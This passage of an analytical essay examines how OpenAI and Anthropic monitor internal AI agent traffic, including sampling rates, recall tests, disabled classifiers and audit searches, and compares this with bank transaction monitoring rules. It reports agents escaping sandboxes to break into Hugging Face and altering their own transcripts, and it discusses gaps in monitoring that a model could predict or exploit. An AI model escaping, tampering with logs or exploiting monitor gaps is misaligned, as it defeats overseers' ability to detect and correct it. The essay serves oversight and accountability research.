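The second layer also receives a random 5% of the items that the first layer let through, so each missed case in the sample represents about 20 missed cases in the traffic. If an agent does something harmful in a single item that the probes miss, the sample will usually miss it too. If the harm is spread over 45 items, the sample has a 90% chance of including at least one of them. The second layer still has to recognise the harm, though, and a model may miss some of the same things as the probes.

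OpenAI also tested the system on recorded incidents and reports that it marked 79.6% of them as urgent. The percentages OpenAI gives for different monitor models are consistent with a set of 93 incidents, which would mean the system marked 74 as urgent and 19 as less urgent. The 95% interval would then be about 70% to 87%. The percentage is much more useful than the phrase "considerably more", because readers can see roughly how many incidents the system did not mark as urgent and how uncertain that share is.

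This result covers only recorded incidents, which are those that somebody or something noticed, so it still doesn't measure the system's recall on all real misbehaviour. An incident that wasn't marked urgent may also have been flagged at a lower level, where a person might have read it later. An outsider should therefore ask what happened to the 19 that weren't marked urgent. The result also applies only to the monitor model tested, so OpenAI would have to repeat the test whenever it changed the model.

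### Anthropic's April 2026 figures

Anthropic has published more detail about the middle of its pipeline. Its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, a model it was then using internally, describes two main monitors, both based on an older Claude model. One reads only what the agent writes, including its reasoning, and the other also reads the prompts the agent receives.

Coverage depends on the type of use. The first monitor reads all of the reasoning from most employees' agents in the most common agent software, and 5% elsewhere when there are signs of tool use. The second reads 25% of the exchanges in which those agents take an action, 0.2% of other internal traffic that shows signs of tool use, and everything the first monitor flags.

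Sampling a quarter of the actions is more effective when harm takes several steps. With ten suspicious steps, the second monitor has a 94% chance of reading at least one. If it samples only 0.2% of actions, the chance is 2%, and the company has to rely on the first monitor to flag something. Anthropic also acknowledged that a model with enough knowledge of its situation could predict some of the gaps, though it thought Mythos Preview was unlikely to exploit them.

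Most flags never reach a person. The second monitor flagged about 1% of the traffic it checked, and a further stage then removed 95% of those flags. Researchers read around 50 agent sessions a week from the whole system. At a company with 10 million monitored items a month, the same rates would produce 100,000 flags, of which 5,000 would survive the filter and about 220 would reach a reader. The last step, which uses AI summaries to choose the most worrying cases, would therefore remove about the same share of flags as the filter before it. The number of cases people read also depends on how much time they have, so a steady 50 a week does not show that risk is steady.

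Anthropic tested the later stage by placing five transcripts from an internal exercise in a day's traffic, and four came through. The 95% interval for that result is 38% to 96%, so the test shows only that the stage doesn't drop nearly everything. Anthropic ran no such test on the filters behind the first monitor, and it regularly changed its filters without checking the effect on recall.

In two real incidents, Mythos Preview accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs. The monitor flagged both, but neither reached the researchers, probably because the later stage concentrated on the most dangerous kinds of behaviour. This may be a sensible use of scarce attention, but it means that finding no mass deletions among the cases people read is no evidence that none occurred.

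The report also shows how much a recall figure depends on the test. The second monitor caught every transcript in a synthetic set showing dangerous or scheming behaviour. It caught 87% of a harder set, but only 63% when Anthropic put a very long stretch of harmless text before each case. It caught almost none of the transcripts that used the best strategy an outside tester devised. A company could honestly publish any of these figures as its detection rate, so anyone judging the programme should ask for all of them and then decide which test is closest to the harm they are worried about.

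### What GovAI asked companies to publish

GovAI criticised Anthropic for reporting how often monitors flagged synthetic attacks but not how many of those attacks got through the later filters to reach a person. The test with five transcripts is a small exception. The table compares GovAI's five recommendations with the published figures.

| GovAI's recommendation | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
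| Report the share of model outputs monitored, by type of use | All but 0.1% of internal coding traffic (March) | Sampling rates for several types of use (April) |
| Report the share of synthetic attacks that reach human review | 79.6% of recorded incidents marked urgent, which is a related measure (October) | 4 of 5, for one of the two monitors (April) |
| Report the share of those that reviewers escalate | No figure in March | No figure in April |
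| Report the time from attack to detection | Review within 30 minutes of the end of a session (March) | No figure in April |
| Make synthetic attacks resemble real ones | Tests on recorded incidents as well as simulated attacks (October) | Synthetic transcripts, human-made attacks and real flagged transcripts (April) |

The companies have done most to meet the recommendation on coverage. In April, Anthropic's offline monitoring left out reinforcement learning and most evaluations, although it had a separate system for training. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a later extension to most other internal use of its frontier agents, without giving a percentage, and a new classifier for higher-risk training environments. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary written for security specialists, notes that the monitoring still missed some employees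 and some work on sensitive computing clusters. OpenAI now monitors every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of its most capable models, according to its October account.

The human stage remains the least documented. Anthropic said in April that it had not evaluated how well its follow-up investigations caught misaligned models, and that they might not reliably catch subtle cases. In the transcript example, reviewers miss more true cases than either the monitor or the triage agent does. If that is at all typical, the share of true cases that reviewers miss could matter more than any figure the companies have published. A company that already has synthetic attacks could measure it with fairly little extra work.

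One argument for keeping some details secret is that a model whose training data describes gaps in monitoring might learn to use them. Anthropic redacted part of its account for this reason. The argument supports withholding which activity goes unmonitored, but it is a much weaker reason to withhold the share of test cases that reviewers escalate, since that figure would be of little help to an agent trying to avoid the monitor.

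### Monitors that weren't running

In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their sandboxes and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, highlights OpenAI's statement that its current monitoring, which had not been running on the test, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

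This was four months after OpenAI had reported coverage of over 99.9%. Both statements can be true, because the test either fell outside the traffic that OpenAI had counted in March or was part of the small share that was not covered. Asking what the total left out would have been more useful than asking for a more precise figure, especially as tests of hacking ability are an obvious place to expect dangerous behaviour.

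OpenAI's claim about what the monitor would have caught is plausible, but it concerns an incident that was already known. The records were not entirely reliable either. According to Henry, the evaluation group METR found that the agents had researched how to alter their own transcripts and had altered parts of about 7% of those it examined. The changes METR found were small, but it could not rule out having missed more skilful ones.

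A different kind of monitor at Anthropic failed for longer. The company uses classifiers to stop people from getting its models' help with biological weapons. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, disclosed that these classifiers had not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the gap lasted from May 2025 to April 2026 and that about 50,000 people had access. According to the article, a setting intended for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging, so the traffic left no flags for anyone to review.

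Anthropic later had an AI model read everything the contractors had typed. It marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from deliberate tests, and 62 came from neither. Staff read those 62 and a random 30 of the tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is reassuring if the model was good at recognising misuse, since people read only some of the transcripts it marked. Anthropic was less reassured about its safeguards in general, and wrote of an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

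Anthropic published a risk report in February, while the gap was open, without considering these platforms. It has since raised its assessment of the February risk from very low to low. No one could have found the problem from the figures in the earlier report, because the contractors' traffic was missing from both the alerts and the denominator.

The absence of false alarms could have revealed the failure. A working monitor nearly always raises some, so a busy route with no flags probably has a broken monitor. If the classifier had flagged the same 1,197 transcripts, it would have raised more than three flags a day on average. Staff tests tend to come in batches, so one quiet day would have meant little, but several weeks without flags should have prompted someone to check. A company-wide total can look normal while one route produces no alerts, which is one reason to ask for counts by route.

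*Anthropic's AI Risk Report*, a commentary on the August report, proposes two other checks. One is to feed known violations into the system regularly. If a company sent one a day and the classifier normally caught 90% of them, three misses in a row would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening by luck, so staff would have good reason to investigate after three days instead of eleven months. But the company would have to send test cases through every route, because those sent through Anthropic's ordinary customer service would have triggered the classifier every day while the contractors' traffic went unchecked.

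The other proposal is to separate logging from blocking. An independent service would record each request before any safeguard handled it, and a second program would compare that record with the monitor's output. The comparison would show which items the monitor had never judged, though not whether its judgements were right. The commentary also describes an agent that deleted many computing tasks outside the reach of offline monitoring. Anthropic could not establish the agent's intent because the logs didn't exist. When logs are missing, the company can't go back and review the activity later, even with a better monitor.

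### Audits that look in the wrong place

A company that discovers a gap will usually search its old records for anything it missed, and what it finds depends on which records it searches. In 2026 Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and reported three security incidents in which its models had affected outside parties. In a follow-up letter, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, asked which models, dates and types of test those runs covered, and whether the company could confirm that there had been no other incidents.

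While collecting transcripts for METR in August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in a set of transcripts that also involved internet access but that its search had missed. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, from which a first scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review. The wider search found the same four incidents and, by Anthropic's account, no others.

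The wider search is much better evidence than the first search, mainly because it includes training environments and many tests that had nothing to do with hacking. It found all four known incidents, but that is consistent with a recall as low as 51%. Anthropic also knew about these incidents when it designed the search, which makes them easier to find than unknown ones. The other 472 million transcripts went through only the first scan, which looked for signs of internet access such as web addresses. It would be useful to read a random sample of these transcripts and report how many were read and how many incidents were found.

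In September, OpenAI published its rules for reporting cases of misalignment, along with six reports, in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Such reports are valuable for learning how models go wrong, but they can't be used to estimate how often, because the number of reports depends on what OpenAI noticed and which cases met its criteria. A company that improved its monitoring might well report more cases.

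### TD Bank and New York's testing rule

TD Bank's case shows how much a monitoring programme can leave unchecked. When the bank pleaded guilty to US charges in October 2024, the Justice Department said that it had left 92% of its transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion, unmonitored between January 2018 and April 2024. The bank had deliberately excluded all domestic electronic transfers through the automated clearing house and most cheques. Three money-laundering networks moved more than $670 million through its accounts between 2019 and 2023.

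If laundering had been spread evenly over TD's transactions, only 8% of it would have passed through the monitor, which would have caught about 7% of the total at 90% recall. Better thresholds or reviewers could not have caught the other 92%. At Anthropic, the cause was a wrong setting that went unnoticed, whereas TD chose what to exclude and kept its compliance budget flat while its business grew. An outsider who saw only the number of alerts would have had trouble telling either case from a quiet period.

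New York has a rule that addresses this kind of failure directly. Part 504 of the state financial regulator's rules, in force since 2017, requires the banks it covers to identify every source of relevant data and to check that the data reach the monitoring system complete and accurate. Banks must test the system from end to end, both before and after they put it into use. The tests have to cover, where relevant, how the bank maps its data and codes its transactions, how its detection rules work, and what goes into and comes out of the system. Each year, the board or a senior officer must certify that the bank complies. (TD's American bank had a federal charter, so the rule did not apply to it.)

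The rule is strongest on the first two of the six questions. A bank that traced every type of transaction from its source to the monitor should notice that cheques never arrive. Part 504 is weaker on the other four questions. It doesn't require banks to reach a minimum recall, plant cases among their reviewers' alerts, or publish the results. A bank could comply and still have reviewers who dismiss real cases, as ING's staff did 49 times with one company. An AI company that had adopted similar tests would probably have found the contractor gap, but it still wouldn't know what its reviewers miss.

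A certificate is also only as good as the checks behind it, and the same may be true of an outside review. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed part of the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They describe their review as relatively lightweight and based only on the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it, but did neither. Reviewers in that position can find weak arguments and missing figures, but they can't discover that a monitor was off if the company doesn't know. To find that out, they would need to put test cases into the live system themselves, choose which routes to use, and follow each case until a person escalated or closed it.
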